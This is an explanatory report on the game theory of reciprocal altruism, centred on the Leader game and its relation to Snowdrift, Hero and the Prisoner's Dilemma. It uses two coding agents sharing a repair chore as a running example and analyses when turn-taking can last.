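# Reciprocal altruism and the Leader game as a test of cooperation among AI agents

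## What are reciprocal altruism and the Leader game?

Reciprocal altruism is help that disadvantages the giver now but benefits them later, because the recipient is likely to return it. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where it explains how unrelated animals could come to help one another. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, usually illustrate it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do well over time if both cooperate in every round. In the Leader game, the two players instead do best when one takes the larger reward and the other accepts the smaller one, so they can share the gains evenly only by taking turns.

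### A chore that either agent could do

Suppose two coding agents, programs that write and test software largely on their own, are working on the same project when a configuration file breaks and neither can run its tests. Either agent could repair the file quickly. If one repairs it, that agent finishes three tasks over the next hour and the other finishes five. If neither repairs it, neither finishes any tasks. If both try to repair it, their edits conflict, and after resolving the conflict each has time for only one task.

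The task counts are payoffs, numbers for how good an outcome is for each player. A payoff table lists them for every combination of moves. This report calls the two moves *take* and *yield*. An agent takes by claiming the better part, here by leaving the repair to the other agent, and yields by letting the other have the better part, here by doing the repair. Many papers call yielding "cooperation" and taking "defection", but these words fit badly here because two "cooperators" get in each other's way. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent whose moves label the rows.

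| | Other takes | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Take** | 0, 0 | 5, 3 |
| **Yield** | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs in any game of this kind are labeled T, S, R and P. A player gets T for taking while the other yields, S for yielding while the other takes, R when both yield and P when both take. Here T=5, S=3, R=1 and P=0. The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they stand for temptation, sucker's payoff, reward and punishment, although in the chore example the "sucker's payoff" is the second highest of the four.

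A symmetric two-player game is a Leader game when T > S > R > P. Takano, Wada and Fukuda (2015), in *Reciprocal Altruism-based Cooperation in a Social Network Game*, also state the condition S + T > 2R, which follows from this order because T and S are each larger than R. If two repairers could split the work instead of colliding, R might rise above S, and the agents would be playing Snowdrift, a closely related game with different prospects for cooperation.

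*Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr* (Rapoport, 1967) explains the name. If each player only ranks the outcomes from best to worst, there are 78 different games with two players and two moves each. Twelve of them look the same to both players, and in eight of those both players like the same outcome best, which leaves four with a real conflict. Rapoport starts each of the four from a cautious outcome, in which both players choose the move whose worst result is least bad. In the chore example, yielding never brings less than 1 and taking can bring 0, so two cautious agents both yield and get 1 each. If only one of them switches to taking, its payoff rises from 1 to 5 and the other's rises from 1 to 3. The agent that switches is called the "leader" because both gain but it gains more. If both switch, both drop to 0. In Rapoport's "hero" game, both players also gain when one switches, but the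 one who switches gains less than the other.

Writers use the names of these games inconsistently. Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, uses "Battle of the Sexes" for the game with Leader's payoff order, while other writers reserve that name for Rapoport's hero game. The order of T, S, R and P therefore identifies a game more reliably than its name does.

### One round, with no past and no future

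A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The game has two equilibria in which neither agent chooses at random. In each, one agent takes and gets 5, while the other yields and gets 3. The taker would fall to 1 by switching, and the yielder would fall to 0. The other two outcomes are not equilibria. If both agents yield, either could go from 1 to 5 by taking, and if both take, either could go from 0 to 3 by yielding.

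Nothing in the table favours one of these over the other. The agents are in identical positions, so any reason for the first to take is also a reason for the second to take. Two copies of the same program with the same inputs and no source of randomness would always make the same move, and so end up with 1 or 0. The problem of getting players in identical positions to make different moves is called symmetry breaking.

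Random choice is one way to break the symmetry, and it gives a third equilibrium. Suppose the other agent takes with probability *p*. Then:

- taking earns 0 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 5*p* on average;
- yielding earns 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2*p* on average.

An agent is willing to randomise only if the two moves earn the same on average, so 5 − 5*p* = 1 + 2*p*, which gives *p* = 4/7. In this mixed equilibrium, both agents take with probability 4/7, and neither can gain by changing its strategy. Marshall expects a large population of strangers who meet only once to settle into a mixture like this, because each agent's better move depends on how common the two moves are in the population.

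This result is poor. On average, the roles differ in 24 of every 49 plays. In 16 of the 49 both agents take and get nothing, and in the remaining 9 both yield and get 1 each. The average payoff is 15/7, or about 2.14, which is less than the 3 per round an agent gets by always doing the repair for a partner who never does. Almost all of the loss comes from choosing independently, and little of it from self-interest. If the two agents could agree in advance on the best common probability of taking, which is 3/7, the average would rise only to 16/7, or about 2.29.

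Agents who alternate get 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, which is nearly twice what the mixed equilibrium gives.

### Partly conflicting interests

The same table shows that the agents' interests conflict only in part. Their combined payoff is 8 when their moves differ, 2 when both yield and 0 when both take. Each agent also prefers even the worse of the two roles, worth 3, to any outcome in which the moves match. So they agree that one should take and the other yield, but disagree about who gets which role. The size of that disagreement is T − S, here 2. If T and S were equal, the agents would face a pure coordination problem, with no reason to disagree about roles. They would have nothing to coordinate on if one agent's gain were always the other's loss.

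A message sent beforehand that doesn't itself change the payoffs could help with the first part, but each agent would still have the same reason to announce that it will take.

Guyer and Rapoport (1969), in *Information effects in two mixed‐motive games*, had pairs of inexperienced volunteers play Leader and Hero, which nobody had yet studied by experiment. They measured cooperation by how often a pair reached efficient outcomes, meaning those that no other outcome improves on for both players, and by how these outcomes were distributed between the two. Pairs cooperated less in Leader than in Hero. One plausible reason is that in Hero the player who breaks the deadlock gets the smaller payoff, so the move does not look selfish. In both games, pairs cooperated more when they knew each other's payoffs as well as their own. This makes sense, since a player who knows only their own payoffs cannot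 tell that their partner also loses from matching moves.

### Playing again

Agents who share a project will meet this kind of chore many times. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the same players face the same payoffs each round and their moves can depend on earlier rounds. Repetition helps the agents break the symmetry between them. Once they have made different moves, even by luck, their histories differ, and a rule such as "whoever took last time yields this time" assigns them different moves. Two agents who randomise as in the mixed equilibrium need about two rounds on average to first make different moves.

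How much the future matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written δ. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead counts δ² times as much, and so on. The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that there is a next round, in which case δ = 0.9 means the game lasts ten rounds on average. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, called the probability of meeting again the "shadow of the future", an idea that Marshall traces to earlier work by the economist Martin Shubik.

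Discounting makes it slightly better to take first. If two agents alternate, the weighted average payoff per round is (5 + 3δ)/(1 + δ) for the one who starts as taker and (3 + 5δ)/(1 + δ) for the other. With δ = 0.9, these are about 4.05 and 3.95, a small difference. With δ = 0.5, they are about 4.33 and 3.67. Who goes first therefore matters more when the agents expect a shorter relationship.

### Trivers's idea and its conditions

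The biologist Robert Trivers set out the theory of returned favours in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it increases another organism's expected offspring and reduces the helper's own. Natural selection ought to eliminate such behaviour. Kinship explains some of it, because relatives share genes, but it cannot explain help between strangers or between species. Trivers argued that helping can increase the helper's own expected offspring overall if the favour is likely to be returned. He also showed how selection can work against cheaters, who accept help and return none, and applied his model to fish that clean parasites off other fish, to the warning cries of birds, and to human beings.

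Takano and colleagues list three conditions that reciprocal altruism needs:

1. The individuals have a long-term relationship.
2. They can recognise each other and remember what the other did.
3. Cooperation brings benefits greater than its costs.

In the simplest case, where one individual helps another, the third condition means that the receiver gains more than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, two individuals who each help the other once both end up 2 ahead. If the giver lost 3 and the receiver gained 1, both would end up worse off even though each had returned the other's help.

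The first condition gives the recipient time to return the favour. The second lets a helper stop helping a cheater. It also separates Trivers's mechanism, which biologists also call direct reciprocity, from looser kinds such as *generalised* reciprocity, which follows the rule "help anyone if someone has helped you". *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* notes that following this rule requires remembering that one received help, but not recognising who gave it.

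Reciprocal cooperation does not require a long memory. In the models of *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, individuals revise their strategies based on the payoffs they remember. Those who remember only the last round become less generous and tend to cooperate less, but remembering two or three past outcomes is enough to sustain reciprocal cooperation. The review *Reciprocity* argues against reserving the term for animals that can weigh costs and benefits, because Trivers did not require this and people rarely return favours that way themselves.

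Clear cases of reciprocal altruism among animals are fairly few, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, probably because animals seldom both meet repeatedly and recognise one another. The best-known candidate is the vampire bat. A bat dies if it goes without food for more than a couple of days, and bats that have fed regurgitate blood for group members that have not. They share mostly with close associates, and more readily with those that have recently shared with them. The entry also points out that such behaviour is altruistic only in the short term. The helper gains more than it loses over its lifetime, so "reciprocal altruism" is something of a misnomer.

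Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton connected the idea to game theory in 1981. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which taking is always the better move in a single round, although both players prefer mutual yielding to mutual taking. Tit-for-tat, which yields in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, earned the highest payoff in a computer tournament between many strategies. Axelrod's usual payoffs show why it does well. They are T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the same four numbers as in the chore example in a different order. A player who always takes against tit-for-tat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while a player who always yields gets 3 every time. Their totals are equal after two rounds, and the taker is behind from the third round on.

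### Is yielding in the Leader game altruistic?

The first two of Trivers's conditions carry over to the Leader game easily, but the third takes more care. In a single round, if the other agent takes, yielding instead of taking raises one's own payoff from 0 to 3 and the other's from 0 to 5, so it helps both. If the other agent yields, yielding too lowers one's own payoff from 5 to 1 and the other's from 3 to 1, so it hurts both. In neither case does an agent give something up for the other's benefit. Marshall proves more generally that a game of this type can be rewritten as a cost to the giver and a benefit to the receiver only if the cost is negative. He concludes that such games are unsuitable for modelling altruism between relatives. He also prefers the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of reciprocal cooperation, because it allows a simpler kind of cooperation. To share the payoffs evenly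 in a game like Leader, players have to coordinate on different moves and then take turns.

The sacrifice appears only when one compares the two roles. An agent that does the repair when it could have had the other do it forgoes 2, and its partner gains 2, so swapping roles creates no surplus. The surplus comes from the clashes that an orderly pair avoids, and it equals the difference between 4 and 15/7 per round. Takano and colleagues still treat the sharing of S and T over repeated plays as reciprocal altruism. That seems a fair use of the term, though a looser one than in the case of the bats, because each agent accepts the worse role now when it can expect the better one later.

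If one agent always takes and the other always repairs, the pair avoids every clash and earns a total of 8 per round, the same as a pair that alternates. The agents get 5 and 3 per round instead of averaging 4 each. An experimenter has to look at who took in each round, because reciprocity and lasting dominance produce the same total.

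## How does the Leader game differ from Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma?

The Leader game, Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma can all use the same four payoffs, but they assign them to different combinations of moves. The assignment determines whether a pair does best when both players yield in every round or when they take turns, and whether a player earns less by yielding.

### Rapoport's four types

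In the cautious outcome, each player avoids the risk of the lowest payoff. The table shows what happens when players leave that outcome in each of Rapoport's four games with a real conflict. All four use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Game | Rapoport's name for the one who switches | Payoff order | Cautious outcome | One switches (switcher, other) | Both switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | leader | T > S > R > P | both yield: 1, 1 | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
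| Hero | hero | T > S > P > R | both take: 1, 1 | 3, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Snowdrift | exploiter | T > R > S > P | both yield: 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | martyr | T > R > P > S | both take: 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

The Leader row is the chore example. Hero reverses Leader's order of R and P, which makes taking the safe move, so cautious players clash by both claiming the better part. A player who gives way helps both, but gets only S while the other gets T, so each hopes the other will give way first. Some writers call the safe move "cooperation" in every game, which changes Hero's order to S > T > R > P but doesn't change the game.

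In Snowdrift, as in Leader, cautious players both yield, but in Snowdrift they do fairly well by it, with a payoff of 3 each. A player who takes alone raises their own payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers the other's from 3 to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the safe move is to take, and a player who yields alone drops from 1 to 0 while the other rises to 5.

Rapoport also noted that in Leader, Hero and Snowdrift, a player gains by switching alone, but both lose if both switch. The Prisoner's Dilemma reverses this, since a player who switches alone loses, but both gain if both switch. Players stuck in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore need to switch together, while in Leader exactly one of them needs to switch.

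Thinking alike is a handicap for players in Leader. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) classifies games partly by whether it matters how similar the players believe they are. A player who is certain the other will make the same move can expect only R or P. R is larger than P in Leader, Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so such a player yields in all three. Two players who reason this way get 3 each in Snowdrift and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 1 each in Leader. If they made different moves in Leader, even the worse-off player would get 3.

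### How Snowdrift turns into Leader

Leader and Snowdrift are easy to confuse because both have two equilibria without random choice, and in each of these one player takes, the other yields, and the taker gets more. Both also fit the category "preemption games" in Rapoport and Guyer's taxonomy, which *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* revises. This category covers games with two efficient equilibria that cautious players miss. The two games differ in the payoff when both players yield.

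In the usual Snowdrift story, as told in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, John and Bill are driving home when a snowdrift blocks the road. Getting home is worth *b* to each, and clearing the road costs *c*, which is less than *b*. If one shovels, he gets *b* − *c* and the other gets *b*. If both shovel, they split the work equally and each gets *b* − *c*/2. If neither does, both get 0.

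With *b* = 5 and *c* = 4, these are the Snowdrift payoffs in the table above. If John and Bill both shovel every time, each averages 3. If they take turns, each alternates between 5 and 1, which also averages 3. The averages are equal for any *b* and *c* because the road needs the same amount of work however the two divide it, so T + S and 2R both equal 2*b* − *c*. *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* uses the same payoffs. Anyone who uses this common version of Snowdrift is already assuming that turn-taking gains nothing over steady mutual yielding.

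Players who alternate average (T + S)/2 per round, while players who both always yield get R each, so alternating gives a higher average payoff when T + S exceeds 2R. This is always true in Leader, because both T and S exceed R. In Snowdrift only T exceeds R, so either pattern can give the higher average.

The chore from the previous section shows how a change in payoffs can turn Snowdrift into Leader. A working configuration file is worth five tasks to each agent, and an agent that repairs it alone loses two of them, so T = 5, S = 3 and P = 0. If each agent loses *k* tasks when both attempt the repair, then R = 5 − *k*.

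| *k* | R | Payoff order | Game | Best even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift | both always yield |
| 1 | 4 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift | tie |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | T > R > S > P | Snowdrift | take turns |
| 2 | 3 | T > R = S > P | Best-shot game | take turns |
| 4 | 1 | T > S > R > P | Leader | take turns |
| 5 | 0 | T > S > R = P | Battle of the Sexes | take turns |
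| 6 | −1 | T > S > P > R | Hero | take turns |

At the top of the table, two repairers help each other so much that both should always do the repair. When *k* reaches 2, the second repairer saves the first no work. Economists call this a best-shot game, because only the largest single contribution counts. When *k* is above 2, the two repairers hinder each other and the game becomes Leader. In the original example, *k* was 4.

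Turn-taking becomes better than mutual yielding as soon as *k* passes 1, while the game is still Snowdrift. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "Snowdrift" which pattern counts as full cooperation, and a study that counts only mutual yielding as success could give a lower score to a pair that takes turns, even when turn-taking is better.

Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, maps where T + S exceeds both 2R and 2P across all twelve symmetric games, and calls this region the "turn-taking phase". It contains every Leader and Hero game, but only some Snowdrift and Prisoner's Dilemma games. Stark calls the Snowdrift games inside it "TT-Chicken", and complains that research on cooperation mostly leaves out games in which T + S is the highest total. The payoff order seems to affect behaviour. In simulations by Browning and Colman (2004), in *Evolution of coordinated alternating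 reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, alternation evolved in Leader and Battle of the Sexes, while steady mutual yielding evolved in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Battle of the Sexes, fishing spots and leader–follower games

Battle of the Sexes is named after a story about two people who want to go out together but prefer different entertainment. Taking means insisting on one's own favourite. In the simplest form, the two get nothing unless exactly one of them insists, so R and P are equal. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, call this structure "Rivalry" and show that breaking the tie between these two lowest payoffs produces Leader if R is slightly higher and Hero if P is slightly higher. This helps explain why different writers have called both games Battle of the Sexes.

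When R and P are equal, a cautious player has no reason to prefer either move, because both can bring the lowest payoff. The revised taxonomy in *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* assumes that players in this position aim for the highest payoff, which leads both to take and get nothing.

*Repeated battle of the sexes* reports a small trial with 13 pairs. A player earned 2 points for taking while the other yielded, 1 for yielding while the other took, and nothing if the moves matched. The players believed that a die roll would decide when to stop, but everyone played six rounds. The best result was 9 points each, which requires that the moves never match and each player takes three times. The mean score was 5.42, somewhat above the 4 points players would average by randomising as in the mixed equilibrium, but well below what orderly turn-taking would earn.

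Hero describes some real conflicts over shared resources. *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) discusses two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a poor one and split the catch if they pick the same spot. Suppose the good spot is worth 5 and the poor one 3. The fishermen get 2.5 each if both choose the good spot and 1.5 each if both choose the poor one, which gives Hero's payoff order. A fisherman who leaves the crowded good spot raises his own catch from 2.5 to 3 and the other's from 2.5 to 5.

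If the good spot were worth more than twice as much as the poor one, half of the good spot would be worth more than all of the poor one, so each player would do better going to the good spot whatever the other did. The order would then be T > P > S > R, which Stark calls "Route Choice" because it resembles traffic on a fast and a slow road. Taking turns would still give the pair more in total, because they would then use both spots. Lau and Mui cite fishermen in Turkey who rotate their spots.

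Leader–follower games differ from the Leader game in timing. In Rapoport's Leader game, both players choose at the same time, and the leader is the one who departs from the cautious outcome. In a leader–follower game, one player moves first in each round and the other sees that move before choosing. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, 2026) studies how this change affects repeated games with two moves, whatever the payoffs.

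One of their examples has Leader's payoff order, with T = 5, S = 3, R = 2 and P = 1. Two players who alternate in that example have no reason to stop when one can see the other's move in advance. Timing matters much more in a single round. If one coding agent could visibly leave the repair to the other before the other chose, the second agent would choose between 3 and 0 and would do the repair. This would remove the symmetry problem and give the first mover the better role.

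### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Neill's turn-taking version

Snowdrift becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when S falls below P. In the shovelling story, this happens when the cost of shovelling is more than getting home is worth to one person but less than it is worth to both together. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 6, a lone shoveller gets −1, which is worse than staying stuck, while two shovellers still get 2 each. Taking is then the better move whatever the other player does.

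A player who is sure that the other will take should yield in Leader, Hero and Snowdrift, but should also take in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lau and Mui classify games suited to turn-taking by this difference, because it affects how patient players have to be for alternation to last.

Most definitions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma add the condition 2R > T + S. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 satisfy it, since mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round and alternation gives an average of only 2.5. Neill's *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma* keeps the payoff order T > R > P > S but reverses the extra condition to T + S > 2R.

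His main example is two companies that each decide whether to release a new version of a product. Releasing costs 2. A company that releases alone captures the whole market, worth 9, and nets 7, while its rival gets nothing. If both wait, they share the market and earn 3 each. If both release, they still share the market but net only 1 each after the release cost. The payoffs are T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Two companies that take turns releasing average 3.5 each per period, against 3 if neither ever releases and 1 if both always do.

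Neill also describes dwarf mongooses, whose young males take turns watching for predators. A second guard at the same post adds little, so the group does better if one stands watch while the others stay safe.

An exchange of gifts can change from an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma into Neill's game. If a gift costs the giver 4 and is worth 8 to the recipient, then T = 8, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −4. Exchanging gifts every time is best, since 2R is 8 and T + S is 4. If the two buy each other duplicates that they have to return, and the trouble lowers each one's payoff by 3, R drops to 1 and 2R to 2, so they would do better to take turns giving. Any reduction greater than 2 has the same effect. Stark derives this shift in general terms, showing that it occurs when helping at the same time makes the help sufficiently less valuable, much as two repairers lose time by editing the same file.

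Exploitation also has a different meaning in Neill's game. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, any taking exploits a partner who yields, whereas players in a reciprocal relationship in Neill's game each take half the time, and a player exploits the other by taking more often than that.

Neill's game and Leader both reward alternation, but failing to alternate lowers payoffs far more in Leader. In Neill's game, companies that never release lose 0.5 of a possible 3.5 per period. In Leader, agents that both attempt the repair every time get 1 instead of 4. Only Neill's game tempts players to take when it is their turn to yield. Taking would raise the yielder's payoff from 0 to 1 in that game but lower it from 3 to 0 in Leader.

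### Does yielding in Leader count as altruism?

Economists often call an act altruistic if it costs the actor something and benefits someone else, whatever the motive. McCullough (2019), in *Behavioral Altruism is an Unhelpful Scientific Category*, points out that even holding a door open for a stranger qualifies. The table applies this definition to the games by showing how each player's payoff changes when one player yields instead of taking.

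| Game | Other takes (self, other) | Other yields (self, other) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1, +4 | −2, +3 |
| Neill's game | −1, +6 | −4, +3 |
| Snowdrift | +1, +5 | −2, +2 |
| Leader | +3, +5 | −4, −2 |

By this definition, yielding is always altruistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Neill's game. In Snowdrift, it is altruistic only towards a player who also yields, which fits the remark in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* that the game models a kind of cooperation different from pure altruism. Yielding is never altruistic in Leader, as explained in the previous section.

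This assumes, however, that the player knows what the other agent will do. Suppose instead that the other agent yields with probability *q*. In the chore example, the player then averages 5*q* by taking and 3 − 2*q* by yielding, so yielding lowers the player's average when *q* is above 3/7. The other agent averages 3*q* if the player takes and 5 − 4*q* if the player yields, so yielding raises the other agent's average when *q* is below 5/7. Between those two values, yielding does meet the economists' definition. At *q* = 1/2, for instance, yielding lowers the player's average from 2.5 to 2 and raises the other agent's from 1.5 to 3.

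Players are most likely to be this unsure of each other before they settle into a pattern. That is the best argument for speaking of reciprocal altruism in Leader. An agent that offers the better role to an unpredictable partner, and later gets it back, takes part in what *Morals Matter in Economic Games* calls "an exchange of altruistic acts". The same holds, more loosely, for an agent that takes the better role and then offers it to a partner who would probably have yielded again.

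The argument weakens once the pair alternates reliably. The agent whose turn it is to yield expects the other to take, so yielding is in its own immediate interest. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* reserves "altruism" for a willingness to give up payoffs for someone else's benefit, and notes that some of the literature separates costly cooperation from "mutualistic" cooperation, which also benefits the cooperator. Under that distinction, yielding in Leader is mutualistic once the alternation is established.

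Other definitions of altruism do not justify the label. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, explains that evolutionary biologists judge altruism by its net effect on lifetime reproduction, while comparative psychologists often judge it by goals or motives. If payoffs stand in for reproduction, a player who gains from alternating over the whole game is not altruistic in the biologists' sense. By that standard, "reciprocal altruism" is a misnomer even for the vampire bats, so the objection applies more to the term itself than to its use for Leader. As for motives, we cannot tell from a record of moves whether a player was generous or predicted well what the other player would do.

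West, Griffin and Gardner warn in *Social semantics* that scientists who use one term for different things can end up in needless disputes. "Turn-taking" is the safer word for what happens in Leader, because it describes the moves without implying a sacrifice. A pair that alternates in Leader has shown that it can coordinate and share the better role. A researcher who wants to know whether players will accept a loss in one round to benefit a partner would do better to use the Prisoner's Dilemma or Neill's game, where yielding always lowers a player's own payoff in that round.

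## When can two self-interested players keep taking turns?

To start alternating, two players who cannot talk must make different moves in at least one round, so that one of them goes first. After that, each needs a reason to yield when its turn to yield comes. Lau and Mui analyse a simple rule that meets both requirements in repeated games, such as Leader, where T exceeds S and T + S is the highest combined payoff.

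### Randomise until the moves differ

The rule has four steps:

1. In the first round, each player takes with probability *p* and otherwise yields.
2. If the moves match, both randomise again with the same *p*.
3. Once the moves differ, each player copies the other's last move, so the two alternate.
4. If either player departs from the alternation, both go back to randomising.

Lau and Mui call the moves Tough and Soft, and write *h*, *l*, *s* and *t* for T, S, R and P. They chose alternation in every round over more elaborate patterns because players in three earlier laboratory studies had alternated this way, typically after failing to coordinate at first.

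Both players follow the same rule because nothing distinguishes them. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, justify this by imagining a public recommendation that one player take and the other yield. Players without names or other distinguishing marks could not tell which role was meant for them, so a usable recommendation must be a single strategy that assigns a next move, or a probability of each move, to every possible history. While their moves match, both players have the same history and must randomise with the same probabilities. The strategy can give them different instructions only after their moves differ.

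### What a turn is worth

Let *G* be the value of a good turn, meaning the discounted total a player expects from now on when it is about to take and the other to yield. Let *B* be the value of a bad turn. A good turn pays T and leads to a bad turn, which pays S and leads back to a good one:

- *G* = T + δ*B* = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²)
- *B* = S + δ*G* = (S + δT)/(1 − δ²)

In the chore example, where T=5, S=3, R=1 and P=0, *G* is about 40.53 tasks and *B* is about 39.47 with a discount factor δ of 0.9. Multiplying these totals by 1 − δ gives the earlier averages of 4.05 and 3.95 tasks per round.

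Let *V* be the value of being back in the randomising phase. A player who yields on its good turn meets another yielder, gets R and starts randomising again. A player who takes on its bad turn meets another taker, gets P and also starts again. Alternation lasts if neither departure pays:

- on a good turn, (T − R) + δ(*B* − *V*) > 0;
- on a bad turn, (S − P) + δ(*G* − *V*) > 0.

The first term in each line is the player's immediate loss, and the second is its later loss. In the chore, *V* is about 36.81. An agent that took the better role on its bad turn would lose 3 tasks immediately and another 3.34 in later rounds.

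Lau and Mui show that the first condition always holds, since neither player gains by giving up a good turn. The second depends on how S compares with P. In Leader, S is larger, so the yielder already loses by taking in that round, and the prospect of a good turn next time adds to the loss. When S exceeds P, for every discount factor between 0 and 1, exactly one *p* makes the rule a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, including after a deviation.

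Alternation in Leader does not need the threat in step 4. The scheduled moves in each round are an equilibrium of the single-round game, so neither player would gain by deviating, even if the other ignored every deviation and kept to the schedule. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) builds its conventions for repeated Battle of the Sexes in the same way.

### How long it takes to start

As in the single-round game, taking and yielding must have the same value for players who randomise. This fixes both *p* and *V*:

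*V* = *p*(P + δ*V*) + (1 − *p*)*G* = *pB* + (1 − *p*)(R + δ*V*)

The middle expression is the value of taking and the last is the value of yielding, when the other player takes with probability *p*. In the chore with δ = 0.9, *p* is 0.502. The players' moves differ in any given round with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or almost exactly one half, so on average they first differ in round two.

Starting from scratch is worth about 3.68 per round, compared with 4 for a pair that shares the roles evenly from the first round. The difference arises because the agents have to break the symmetry without talking. Over the whole relationship, each agent loses about 3.2 tasks, or roughly one wasted round. A message that settled who goes first could prevent this loss.

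| Discount factor | Probability of taking | Average round in which moves first differ | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.518 | 2.00 | 2.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.502 | 2.00 | 3.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 3.97 |

The top row shows the single-round mixed equilibrium, where the taker ends up 2 tasks ahead of the yielder, so both players are more likely to take than yield. With alternation at δ = 0.9, going first is worth only about 1 task more than going second, so the players have less reason to insist on it. Patience barely changes how long the pair takes to start alternating. It raises the average mainly because the wasted round matters less in a longer relationship.

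### When players need patience

Yielding while the other player takes is a sacrifice when P exceeds S, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a variant with T=8, R=3, P=1 and S=0, T + S exceeds 2R. The player whose turn it is to yield gets 0 and could get 1 by taking. If the other player responded by taking for ever, neither could get more than 1 per round after that. With a discount factor of δ, keeping to the schedule is worth 8δ/(1 − δ²) to the player due to yield, and breaking it is worth 1/(1 − δ). Keeping to it is worth at least as much when 8δ ≥ 1 + δ, which means δ must be at least 1/7.

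The general threshold is (P − S)/(T − P). Lau and Mui derive the same threshold for their own rule, which is an equilibrium only when the discount factor exceeds it. As the discount factor falls towards the threshold, *p* rises towards 1, so going back to randomising turns into permanent mutual taking. The threshold is 1/6 in Neill's product-release game and 3/4 in an example from Lau and Mui with T=6, R=2.3, P=2 and S=−1.

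In the 8, 3, 1, 0 game, turn-taking requires less patience than steady mutual yielding, even though each player must accept the lowest payoff every other round. Steady mutual yielding, backed by the same threat of permanent taking, needs a discount factor of at least 5/7, because a player who takes alone raises their payoff from 3 to 8 in that round. A player who takes out of turn raises it only from 0 to 1, because the other player is already taking.

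For the chore, the formula gives −3/5, so Leader players need no patience to keep alternating. How much they lose while getting started still depends on their patience.

### Unequal roles and the fight to go first

A bigger gap between the roles seems likely to make both players push harder for the better one and so delay the first successful round. Lau and Mui test this by raising the ratio T/S while holding T + S, R and P fixed. Delay always grows with inequality when P exceeds S, and also when S exceeds P and P is at least as large as R, as in Hero. Neither case covers Leader, where both S and R exceed P.

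The exception arises because delay is shortest when *p* is one half. If mutual yielding gives a fairly good payoff and a clash gives a bad one, the players start out too cautious, with *p* below one half. A larger prize for taking then raises *p* towards one half and shortens the delay. Lau and Mui illustrate this with a Snowdrift game in which delay first falls and then rises as the roles become more unequal.

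The same can happen in Leader. If two simultaneous repairs in the chore left each agent with 2.5 tasks instead of 1, *p* would be 0.42 and the moves would first differ after 2.05 rounds on average. Changing T and S from 5 and 3 to 5.4 and 2.6 would cut this delay to 2.02 rounds. In the original chore, where R is 1, changing T and S to 6 and 2 raises *p* to 0.54 and the delay to 2.01 rounds. These differences are tiny because each player soon gets both roles, whoever goes first.

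Inequality matters much more if the first player to take alone keeps the better role for good. Bhaskar calls this convention "bourgeois" and those that share the better role "egalitarian". In the chore with δ = 0.9, having the better role permanently is worth 50 tasks and having the worse one only 30. Both players therefore take with probability 0.87, and their moves first differ after about 4.5 rounds. The average payoff is 2.97, slightly less than the 3 a player could have had by giving in from the start, so competing for the better role cancels out the benefit of winning it.

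More patience makes this contest longer. At δ = 0.99 it lasts about 34 rounds on average, and the average payoff is still only 3.00. Kuzmics and colleagues prove a related result for games in which both players get nothing when their moves match. In these games, symmetric play cannot come close to full efficiency while dividing the gains unequally, because patient players mind each lost round less but also hold out for longer. The proof covers strategies that randomise in the same way after every failed round, and Kuzmics and colleagues conjecture that the result holds more widely.

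Bhaskar compares the two conventions in a class of games that includes Leader, each played twice. Whenever T and S differ, swapping roles after the first success gives both players a higher expected payoff than keeping them. In the chore without discounting, the two-round totals are 5.34 tasks for swapping and 4.97 for keeping.

If T and S were equal, the two conventions would be equally good, and the players would have no reason to expect one over the other. Even after settling who does what in round one, they would face the same problem in round two, because a player who swaps clashes with a partner who keeps. A slight conflict of interest removes this problem by making one convention better for both players. This is a rather surprising advantage of Leader over a pure coordination game, but it requires players who can work out which convention is better and trust their partner to do the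 same.

### Fairer sequences than strict alternation

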